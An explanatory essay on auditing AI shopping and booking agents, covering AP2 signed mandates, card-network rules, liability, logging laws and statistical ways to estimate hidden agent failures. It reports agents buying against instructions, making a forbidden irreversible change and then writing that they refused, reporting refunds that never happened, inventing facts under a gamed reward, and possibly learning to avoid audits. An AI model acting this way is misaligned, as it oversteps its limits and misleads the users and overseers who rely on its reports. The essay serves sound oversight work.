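The records that companies already keep may not add up to an audit trail. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the company behind the agent has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, a digital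 pass that the customer may have approved weeks earlier.

Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records and is linked to signed limits on what the agent may do. The retailer would check those limits before accepting an order, and every company would keep its records in a form that reveals later changes.

### Signatures and chained logs

A *digital signature* is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact document. If someone later changes a price in it from €139 to €112, the check fails. A valid signature shows who signed a statement, but the statement can still be false. For example, an agent that visited one site can sign a statement that it compared twenty.

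A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can produce a different document with that hash. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters the fifth entry leaves a mismatch in the sixth, and has to recompute every later entry to cover it up. The log's owner could do that, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. The hashes can't show whether an action was left out of the log in the first place.

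### The Lyon booking in signed records

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed documents called *mandates*. An *open mandate* contains the user's limits, and a *closed mandate* authorizes one specific purchase. Each type includes a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for the money. If the Lyon hotels accepted AP2, a booking in the traveller's absence could go as follows.

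1. The traveller makes her request in ordinary words.
2. The agent turns it into limits, such as a maximum total of €300 and a list of acceptable hotels.
3. A screen that runs on ordinary software, without a language model, shows her the limits. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
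4. The agent searches and picks a room, and the hotel signs a checkout document with the details and the price.
5. The agent signs the closed mandates, which include a hash of that checkout.
6. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token. The hotel checks the purchase, and its payment processor checks the payment.
7. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts, and the agent reports to the traveller.

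Different mistakes would show up in different places.

| Mistake | Where it would show |
|---|---|
| The agent turns "under €150 a night" into a total of €400 | Her original message, compared with the signed limits |
| It picks a hotel that is not on her list | The hotel's check, which should stop the purchase |
| It books the wrong month | The signed checkout, compared with her message |
| It accepts a non-refundable rate | The signed checkout, if the hotel includes its cancellation terms |
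| It reports a booking that the hotel rejected | The hotel's error receipt, compared with the agent's report |
| It sends the hotel her calendar | A log of outgoing messages, which AP2 does not define |
| It passes over the €112 room | Saved search results, which AP2 does not define either |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably stop outsiders from hijacking a language model with planted instructions. AP2's checks therefore run in ordinary code and do not depend on what the agent reports about itself.

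The weakest point is the second step, where the agent translates the request. AP2 has ready-made limits for merchants, items, amounts and payment dates, among others, but none for walking distance, noise or free cancellation. Developers can define new limits if they specify how software should evaluate them. A hotel whose software does not recognize a limit has to treat it as unmet, so the traveller may have to come back and approve the purchase herself. The €300 limit would also allow three nights at €99. If the agent leaves the €112 hotel off the list, the traveller excludes it when she signs.

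AP2's first version included a plain-language description of the request in the signed document, but version 0.2 replaces it with structured limits. Luitel recommends that the company behind the agent also keep the original request, so investigators can compare the limits with the user's words.

AP2 also has a mode in which the traveller approves the final checkout herself. She could then catch a wrong date before paying, but she would have to return to a task she wanted to hand over.

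### What Visa and Mastercard require

Card networks distinguish purchases in which the customer takes part from charges that a merchant makes later to a stored card. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that a booking fits neither category when an agent makes it in the traveller's absence at a hotel she has never dealt with. The usual security checks also fail, since an agent typically runs in a data centre and cannot receive a code by text message.

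According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's public rules expressly covered purchases by agents as of April 2026. They require identity verification to Visa's specifications and a token in place of the card number. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol adds three signatures, which show the network's approval of the agent, the customer it acts for and the payment details it may use. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants within limits set by cardholders.

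Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents in April. The company handles them through separate programmes, such as Agent Pay, whose tokens tie an agent to one user. In March it introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that the system links the customer's identity, instructions and transaction in a single tamper-resistant record that all parties can consult in a dispute.

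Such records may not be kept long enough. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, reports that Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. If that period starts at the booking, a traveller who booked in October for March would arrive after it ended. The newsletter also reports that the dispute system does not yet collect evidence of how an agent interpreted a request or why it chose one option over another.

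### Who pays for an authorized but unwanted purchase

The traveller may not want the room even if every signature is valid and the agent kept within her limits. AP2 leaves disputes for others to resolve. Its first version offered a non-binding guide, in which the key evidence depends on what the user signed. If she approved the final cart, her approval counts against her even if the agent picked the wrong item. If the agent bought in her absence, an adjudicator compares the purchase with her limits. The €139 room is within them, so this comparison would favour the hotel.

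In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorized debit-card payments and bank transfers. FBT Gibbons describes a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Because she gave the agent access to her account, the payment may count as authorized, and she may lose the right to dispute it as unauthorized.

Riedl and Desai (2025) are more optimistic in *AI Agents and the Law*. They expect that a bank or card company can often reverse a purchase if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. That would help the customer who never asked for a shirt. It is less likely to help someone whose agent chose badly within limits she had signed, and for now she will probably bear the loss unless the seller or card company chooses to refund her.

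American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. It is unclear whether an overpriced but suitable room would count as erroneous. Protection is weakest when an agent pays in stablecoins, digital currencies that track an ordinary currency. FBT Gibbons notes that x402, a system for such payments, has no built-in way for a customer to reverse a payment.

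### When one agent vouches for another

The traveller's agent may hire a search agent, which may hire a third agent to summarize hotel reviews. AP2 does not yet cover agents that pass their authority to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for monitoring such chains, with lighter and more intensive options on five points.

| | Lighter monitoring | More intensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
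| What to check | The reservation at the end | The search while it is under way |
| How to observe it | Look for changes in a shared system | Ask the agent for its status |
| How far to look inside | Requests and results only | Reasoning and memory as well |
| How to handle private data | The agent hands it over | The agent proves a fact about the data without revealing it |
| How far down the chain | Only the agent hired directly | Signed reports on the agents below it |

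The last row matters most here, because the traveller's agent has no contract with the review agent and may not know it exists. In the proposal, the search agent checks the reviews and sends the traveller's agent a signed report on their quality. The traveller's agent then monitors how well the search agent monitors others. Responsibility follows the contracts, so if a bad summary causes a loss, the traveller's agent holds the search agent liable, and the search agent seeks compensation from the review agent. To keep responsibility from getting lost in a long chain, an agent at certain points must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the user for new authority.

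A signed report proves only that the search agent vouched for the work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 review summaries are wrong and the search agent catches 60 of them. It forwards the other 940 summaries with valid signatures, and 40 of those (4.3%) are wrong. Checking the signatures would not reveal any of these errors. The search agent may also have a reason to be lenient, since rejecting a summary delays its own work and payment.

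Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how an agent monitors others. To do this properly, the certifier would have to give the search agent summaries with known errors and count how many the agent catches. A certificate confirming only that a checking procedure exists would provide no information about the missing 40.

Their framework also treats work as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period. This suits disputes between companies that inspect what they receive, but an error the client doesn't notice in time would count as success, much as Intercom counts a customer who leaves without replying as a resolved case. If the client discovered the error later, the agent's reputation could still suffer. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual proposal for handling disputes between agents, separates whether the cryptographic proof is valid from whether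 the work satisfied the contract.

### Loyalty, accounts and the duty to keep logs

In common-law agency, *loyalty* means a human agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything the relationship covers. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If he finds them for $9,000, he may not bill $10,000 and keep the difference. The agent must also keep and present *accounts* of the money and property he receives or pays out for the principal.

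Accounts would expose the widget buyer, because they would show a payment of $9,000, but they would not expose every disloyal choice. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500, and an AI agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450. It buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The accounts would correctly show a payment of $450, and the user may never learn of the lower offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

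Software faces no penalties itself, so someone else has to answer for it. Riedl and Desai think courts may turn to the companies that train or deploy agents, and urge developers to train models to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. This is compatible with Cheong and colleagues' view that an AI agent cannot itself owe these duties. Stanford University and the American consumer organization Consumer Reports are working on loyal agents in a joint project called Loyal Agents. According to FBT Gibbons, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a notice in August 2025 asking the narrower question of whether representatives who access consumers' financial data should owe them a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that includes loyalty.

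The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The original start date for most such systems was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. The logging duty doesn't cover an ordinary booking agent like the traveller's, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not hotel booking.

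An American bill, the AI AGENT Act, comes closer to her case. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026. It would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for auditable records. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across the agent's company, the retailer and the payment service. NIST's project on agent identity starts with agents inside organizations and leaves consumer agents for later. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

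### Finding the €112 room in the record

An AP2 record of the Lyon booking could prove that the traveller allowed €300, that the agent spent €278 and that the hotel accepted the booking. All of this could be true even if the agent chose poorly. According to AP2's documentation, an agent may choose badly, and the limits are there to cap the damage. Two nights at €112 would have cost €224, so the €300 limit meant she could overpay by at most €76, and she overpaid by €54. A limit of €120 a night would have ruled out the €139 room, but she would have needed to know what rooms cost in Lyon that week to set it.

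A reviewer can tell from the record that the agent missed a cheaper room only if someone also saved the list of options. The records the reviewer needs depend on how the agent missed the room.

| Why she did not get the €112 room | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| The agent received the offer and ranked it too low | The complete list of offers, as the booking sites returned it |
| The agent filtered it out | The search terms and filters |
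| The company behind the agent favours a partner | The offers and the company's instructions to the agent |
| The agent never searched the site that listed it | The list of sites searched, and an independent search of the others at the same time |

The company's instructions belong in the log because they can outrank the user's. Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, which required models to follow the platform first, then the developer and then the user. In the flight-booking experiments, a list of the flights would have shown the preference for certain airlines but not the hidden instructions that named them as sponsors.

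Even with a complete list, the auditor would have to ask the traveller whether she would have preferred the €112 room to one that was six minutes closer to the conference centre.

### Privacy, cost and logs that agents write themselves

AP2 limits what each company sees. The agent shows the hotel only the part of the list the hotel needs to check, so the hotel can find its own name without learning which rivals she would accept. Her price limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment. This protects her bargaining position as well as her privacy, since a hotel that knew she would pay €150 might ask for that much.

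More detailed logs put more of the user's private data at risk. A log that could explain every choice might include her messages, her calendar and the hotels she rejected, which would make it worth stealing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let an agent prove a statement about data without revealing the data. An agent might prove, for instance, that no offer it saved was both within her limits and cheaper than the one it chose, but the proof wouldn't cover offers it hadn't saved.

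Storage is a minor expense. If each search returns 300 offers of one kilobyte each, the results for a million bookings take up 300 gigabytes. Cryptographic proofs and independent checks take more computing and time, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that only wealthier users would get them. They propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone, with compulsory checks for sensitive tasks such as financial transactions. For small, routine tasks, they accept that elaborate checking may cost more than the task is worth.

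A more basic weakness of logs that agents write about themselves is that the entries can be false from the start. The agents that made up a file's contents, or reported a refund that never happened, could have signed those statements and stored them in a tamper-evident log, which would only have protected the false statements from later changes. Receipts from the hotel and the payment processor are stronger evidence because the agent does not write them.

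Booking sites could sign the lists of search results they return, as hotels sign the checkout in AP2. Then an agent could not remove the €112 room from a list without invalidating the signature. It could still leave out the whole list, so ordinary software outside the model should record every request and reply. The company behind the agent normally owns that software and may earn a commission on the €139 room. Giving an outsider the latest hash at each booking would prevent the company from rewriting the log later, but not from recording selectively.

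The traveller would probably not find the cheaper room in such a log, since people missed many errors in much shorter traces. An auditor with access to the saved offers could use a program to list every cheaper room that met her limits, then ask her about those that looked better.

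## Estimating hidden failures from a checked sample

Checking the saved offers and then asking the traveller about them takes too long to do for every booking. But a company or outside auditor can do this for a random sample of bookings and use the results to estimate the number of failures among the rest.

### Fourteen failures in 200 bookings

In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 booking requests in a month and 12 travellers complain. An auditor picks 200 of the requests at random and checks each against the traveller's message, the agent's log and the hotel's record. Fourteen of the 200, or 7%, are failures, so the best estimate for all 1,000 requests is 70.

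Another random sample of 200 requests would probably contain a few more or fewer failures. The 95% interval, which allows for this variation, runs from about 4% to 11%, or roughly 40 to 115 failures. Its width depends mainly on how many requests the auditor checks, so 200 checks would estimate the failure rate among a million requests almost as precisely as among 1,000. Halving the width would take about 800 checks.

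If all 12 complaints were about real failures, 17% of the failures led to a complaint, so the complaint rate of 1.2% is about a sixth of the failure rate. But the company can't simply multiply next month's complaints by six, because the sample is compatible with a multiplier from about 3.5 to 9.5, and the right one will change if the agent's reports become more convincing. Complaints are still a good way to find individual problems to fix.

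These estimates require the auditor to choose bookings at random. An auditor who picked suspicious-looking bookings would find more failures per hour but could not infer the failure rate among the rest. The auditor also has to sample from a list of every request. A sample drawn from the hotels' reservations would miss every case in which the agent reported a booking it never made.

### When a sample contains no failures

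If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n checks without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 clean checks, that is 1%, or ten failures in every 1,000 bookings. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks.

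The rule of three assumes that a check would reveal any failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of tests, the agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations, which would put the failure rate below 3% by that rule. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule, so a pass was hardly any evidence that the order was right.

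### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

A company may prefer to have a language model judge every booking. If it knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the result with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let π be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge flags, and c the share of good bookings that it clears. The judge flags some real failures and some good bookings, so the total share it flags is

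f = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

If the judge flags 15% of all bookings, catches 60% of failed ones and clears 90% of good ones, the estimated failure rate is (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 10%. Among 1,000 bookings with 100 failures, this judge would flag 60 failed bookings and 90 good ones, which is 150 bookings, or 15% of the total.

The raw figure of 15% is too high here, but in other cases a raw figure can be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This judge switches from overstating to understating at a true failure rate of 20%.

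The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides any error in f by s + c − 1, which is then small. The table compares the judge above with one that catches 30% of failures and clears 80% of good work. The true failure rate is 10% in both columns.

| | Catches 60%, clears 90% | Catches 30%, clears 80% |
|---|---|---|
| s + c − 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of bookings flagged | 15% | 21% |
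| Estimate if the flagged share happens to be 1 point higher | 12% | 20% |
| Estimate if the flagged share happens to be 2 points lower | 6% | −10% |

The formula can produce a negative failure rate, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of c used only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If a gate flags nothing, as in the food-ordering test, f is zero and the formula cannot give a positive rate, however many orders went wrong.

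A judge's error rates may also change when the agent does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. A booking company that updates its agent should therefore measure its judge's error rates again before comparing the two versions.

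### Combining many cheap judgments with a few careful ones

To measure the judge, the auditor must check some bookings carefully. If the auditor chooses those bookings at random, the checks alone give an estimate of the failure rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the judge to make that estimate more precise.

In another invented example, a judge flags 15% of 100,000 bookings. An auditor carefully checks a random 200 of them and finds 20 failures (10%). The judge had flagged 32 of those 200 (16%), so it overstated the sample's failure rate by 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from the overall 15% gives an estimated failure rate of 9%. The auditor can also reach 9% by subtracting one point from the sample's 10%, because the judge's flag rate was one point higher in the sample than overall, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than average.

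The method doesn't require an accurate judge, because the careful checks measure its bias. But a poor judge adds noise. In the version described in *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), the data determine how much weight w to give the judge:

estimate = checked failure rate + w × (share flagged overall − share flagged among the checked).

The estimate uses only the careful checks when w is 0 and is the same as the original method when w is 1. The table shows the approximate margin of error for 200 careful checks, a true failure rate of 10% and a very large number of quick judgments.

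| | Judge catches 60%, clears 90% | Judge catches 90%, clears 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful checks alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±9.0 points | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±4.9 points | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±3.8 points | ±2.2 points |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is far worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the careful checks only to measure s and c and ignores the failure rate among the checked cases. The correction is more useful when that rate doesn't reflect the real one, for example because the auditor deliberately collected many failures. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid in that situation as long as the judge's s and c are the same for checked and unchecked cases.

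At the best weight, the weaker judge helps about as much as 40 extra careful checks, and the stronger one about as much as 520. *PPI++* estimates this weight from the same small sample, so the weight can be wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the method beats careful checks alone only if the judge's verdicts correlate well enough with the truth. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of careful checks. That is 0.07 for 200 checks and 0.35 for ten. Failures are yes-or-no data, so these thresholds are only rough guides, but the weaker judge's correlation of 0.42 would be well above the threshold for 200 checks and only slightly above the one for ten.

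### Dividing a budget between cheap and careful checks

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to spend a fixed budget on labels for training a model to answer yes-or-no questions. A careful label cost $1, while a label from a small, less accurate model cost $0.10. Budgets up to $64 were best spent on cheap labels alone, and budgets of $256 to $512 on many cheap labels and some careful ones. Above about $1,000, buying only careful labels was generally best.

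This pattern doesn't carry over to estimating a failure rate. A model can learn from labels that are right more often than not, but an auditor with 640 cheap judgments and no careful ones can't tell how biased the judgments are. Some careful checks are necessary at any budget, and the question is whether to buy cheap ones as well. If ρ is the correlation between judge and truth, and k is the price of a cheap judgment as a fraction of a careful one, standard sampling theory says that the judge is worth buying only when

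√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√k < 1.

At a tenth of the price of a careful check, the weaker judge in the table fails this test (1.04), so the auditor should spend the whole budget on careful checks. The weaker judge would be worth using only if it cost less than about a twentieth as much as a careful check. The stronger judge passes easily (0.79). With the stronger judge, the best way to split $1,000 is about $660 for careful checks and $340 for cheap judgments, which gives the same precision as nearly 1,600 careful checks alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of careful checks needed to detect a difference of a given size.

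### Planted tasks with known answers

All these estimates depend on the accuracy of the careful checks. If the auditor doesn't know about the €112 room, that failure won't be counted. Testers can avoid this problem by planting tasks whose answers they already know, as economists did with faulty laptops.

*AgentAudit* (2026) gives agents tasks in simulated services for travel, payments, email and other purposes. In one task, the cheapest flight from Delhi to Mumbai is AI 1745 at ₹5,000. This answer is stored where the agent's model can't see it, and a program compares the agent's result with it. The environments also contain tools the task doesn't require, so testers can see whether the agent uses them.

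Testers learn little from a planted task unless they run it repeatedly. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models many times on 20 office tasks and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop because a committee had not yet approved an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change anyway in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the failure 84% of the time, and testers would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

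None of the tasks went wrong on every run. Among the 13 model-task combinations that caused damage in the first group of models, an average of 80% of runs looked clean, compared with 57.5% in a second, smaller group. Models from one family also made the forbidden change but wrote that they had refused, so a reviewer who read only the transcript would have credited them with caution.

Auditors can estimate how often an agent fails its users from a random sample of real tasks, but planted tasks show only how it handles those tasks. An agent that fails 5% of planted bookings may fail more or fewer real ones, depending on how closely the plants resemble real requests and whether the agent recognizes them. Auditors can also use plants to measure a judge. If they hide 100 known failures among ordinary bookings and the judge flags 60, this gives an estimate of s, though real failures may be harder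 to spot.

### Checking again after the consequences have appeared

Some failures happen or become visible only after the day of the booking. Suppose that of the 14 failures in the first example, the auditor could have found eight the next day, four more when the travellers arrived, and the last two when their card statements came. An auditor who stopped after one day would have reported a failure rate of 4% instead of 7%.

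The auditor should sample requests as they come in and follow up on each one selected. Choosing only from travellers who completed their stay would leave out those who found no room at the hotel and went elsewhere.

Ratings can change for the same reason, as they did in *RLHS*, but immediate ratings are not always misleading. For the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, participants' first ratings correlated with the quality of their purchases. A company could rate a sample of bookings twice to find out whether its immediate ratings are informative.

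A second rating still won't reflect the €112 room unless someone tells the traveller about it. An auditor could show her the room the agent chose and the ones it rejected, at the prices available at the time, and ask which she would have chosen. Leaving the agent's choice unmarked would make her less likely to favour it just because she had slept there.

Many people won't answer. If the auditor asks 200 travellers, 80 reply and 12 of those prefer a rejected room, that is 15% of those who replied. The share of all 200 who prefer a rejected room could be anywhere from 6% to 66%, depending on the 120 who didn't reply. Paying people to take part would narrow this range more than asking another 200 with the same response rate.

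The next table shows which of the four questions about a booking each method can answer.

| | Did the agent do the task? | Did it do it as asked? | Was it the best choice for her? | Were the means acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of a random sample | Yes | Yes | Only with saved offers and her opinion | As far as the log covers them |
| Cheap judge with correction | As an overall rate | As an overall rate | Only if the careful checks cover it | Only if the careful checks cover it |
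| Planted task | Yes, for the test | Yes, for the test | Yes, by the testers' criteria | Yes, for the temptations they planted |
| Later check | Yes, including bookings that fall through | Yes, including hidden terms | Rarely | Sometimes, as when a receptionist queries a discount |
| Asking again with the rejected options | No | Partly, if she explains what she meant | Yes, among the saved offers | Only if she also learns what the agent did |

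### When random audits make honesty pay

Audits can also change behaviour. Suppose a company saves an amount G each time its agent searches one site and reports having searched twenty. An auditor checks a share p of the reports, and a false one costs the company a penalty F. On average, lying earns G − pF more than honesty, so honesty is at least as profitable when

pF ≥ G.

If the company saves €5 per search and the auditor checks 5% of reports, the penalty has to be at least €100. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same calculation for people who might misstate their savings to qualify for welfare benefits.

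If an audit detects only 60% of false reports, the penalty must rise to €167. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds that a liar who is caught may also lose the original gain. If the company has to repay the €5, a further penalty of €95 is enough when detection is perfect. The penalty must apply to false reports, not to admitted failures.

The human reviewers who do the careful checks are also tempted to skip work. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes schemes that pay reviewers according to their answers on a small share of cases where the truth is known. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), studies how small the share of checked cases can be while still making honest work the reviewers' best choice.

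A model has no money to lose, so the equivalent of a fine is a penalty subtracted from its reward during training, which makes the penalized behaviour less likely. After training, a failed audit has no effect on the model unless the developer uses the result to retrain it, though the company that runs the agent can still be fined or lose a contract.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested audits during training. They trained a small language model with a reward model that was cheap to run but could not verify facts and gave higher scores to confident details. Without audits, the trained model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% of probes. In the audited runs, a more accurate reward replaced the original one on a random share of answers, with an added penalty if the original had been much too high.

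Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 deterred less than auditing 20% with a fine of 5, although by the formula they should deter equally, since pF is 1 in both cases. Independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time with rare, heavy fines and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones, compared with 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the training process, in which a few huge fines can dominate an update. The models had only one to two billion parameters and answered questions instead of making bookings, so larger agents may respond differently.

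They also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever two low-compute reward models disagreed strongly about it. These worked about as well per audit as random ones, but the share of audited answers drifted from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which could mean that the model was learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

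A model has a stronger incentive to evade an audit when its own reports determine what auditors check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that must state which factors influenced a hiring decision, where auditors focus on the factors it calls important. A model that maximizes its reward would report that no factor mattered, because any other answer makes a check more likely. Similarly, if auditors checked only the bookings where an agent mentioned a difficulty, training would favour an agent that never mentions one.
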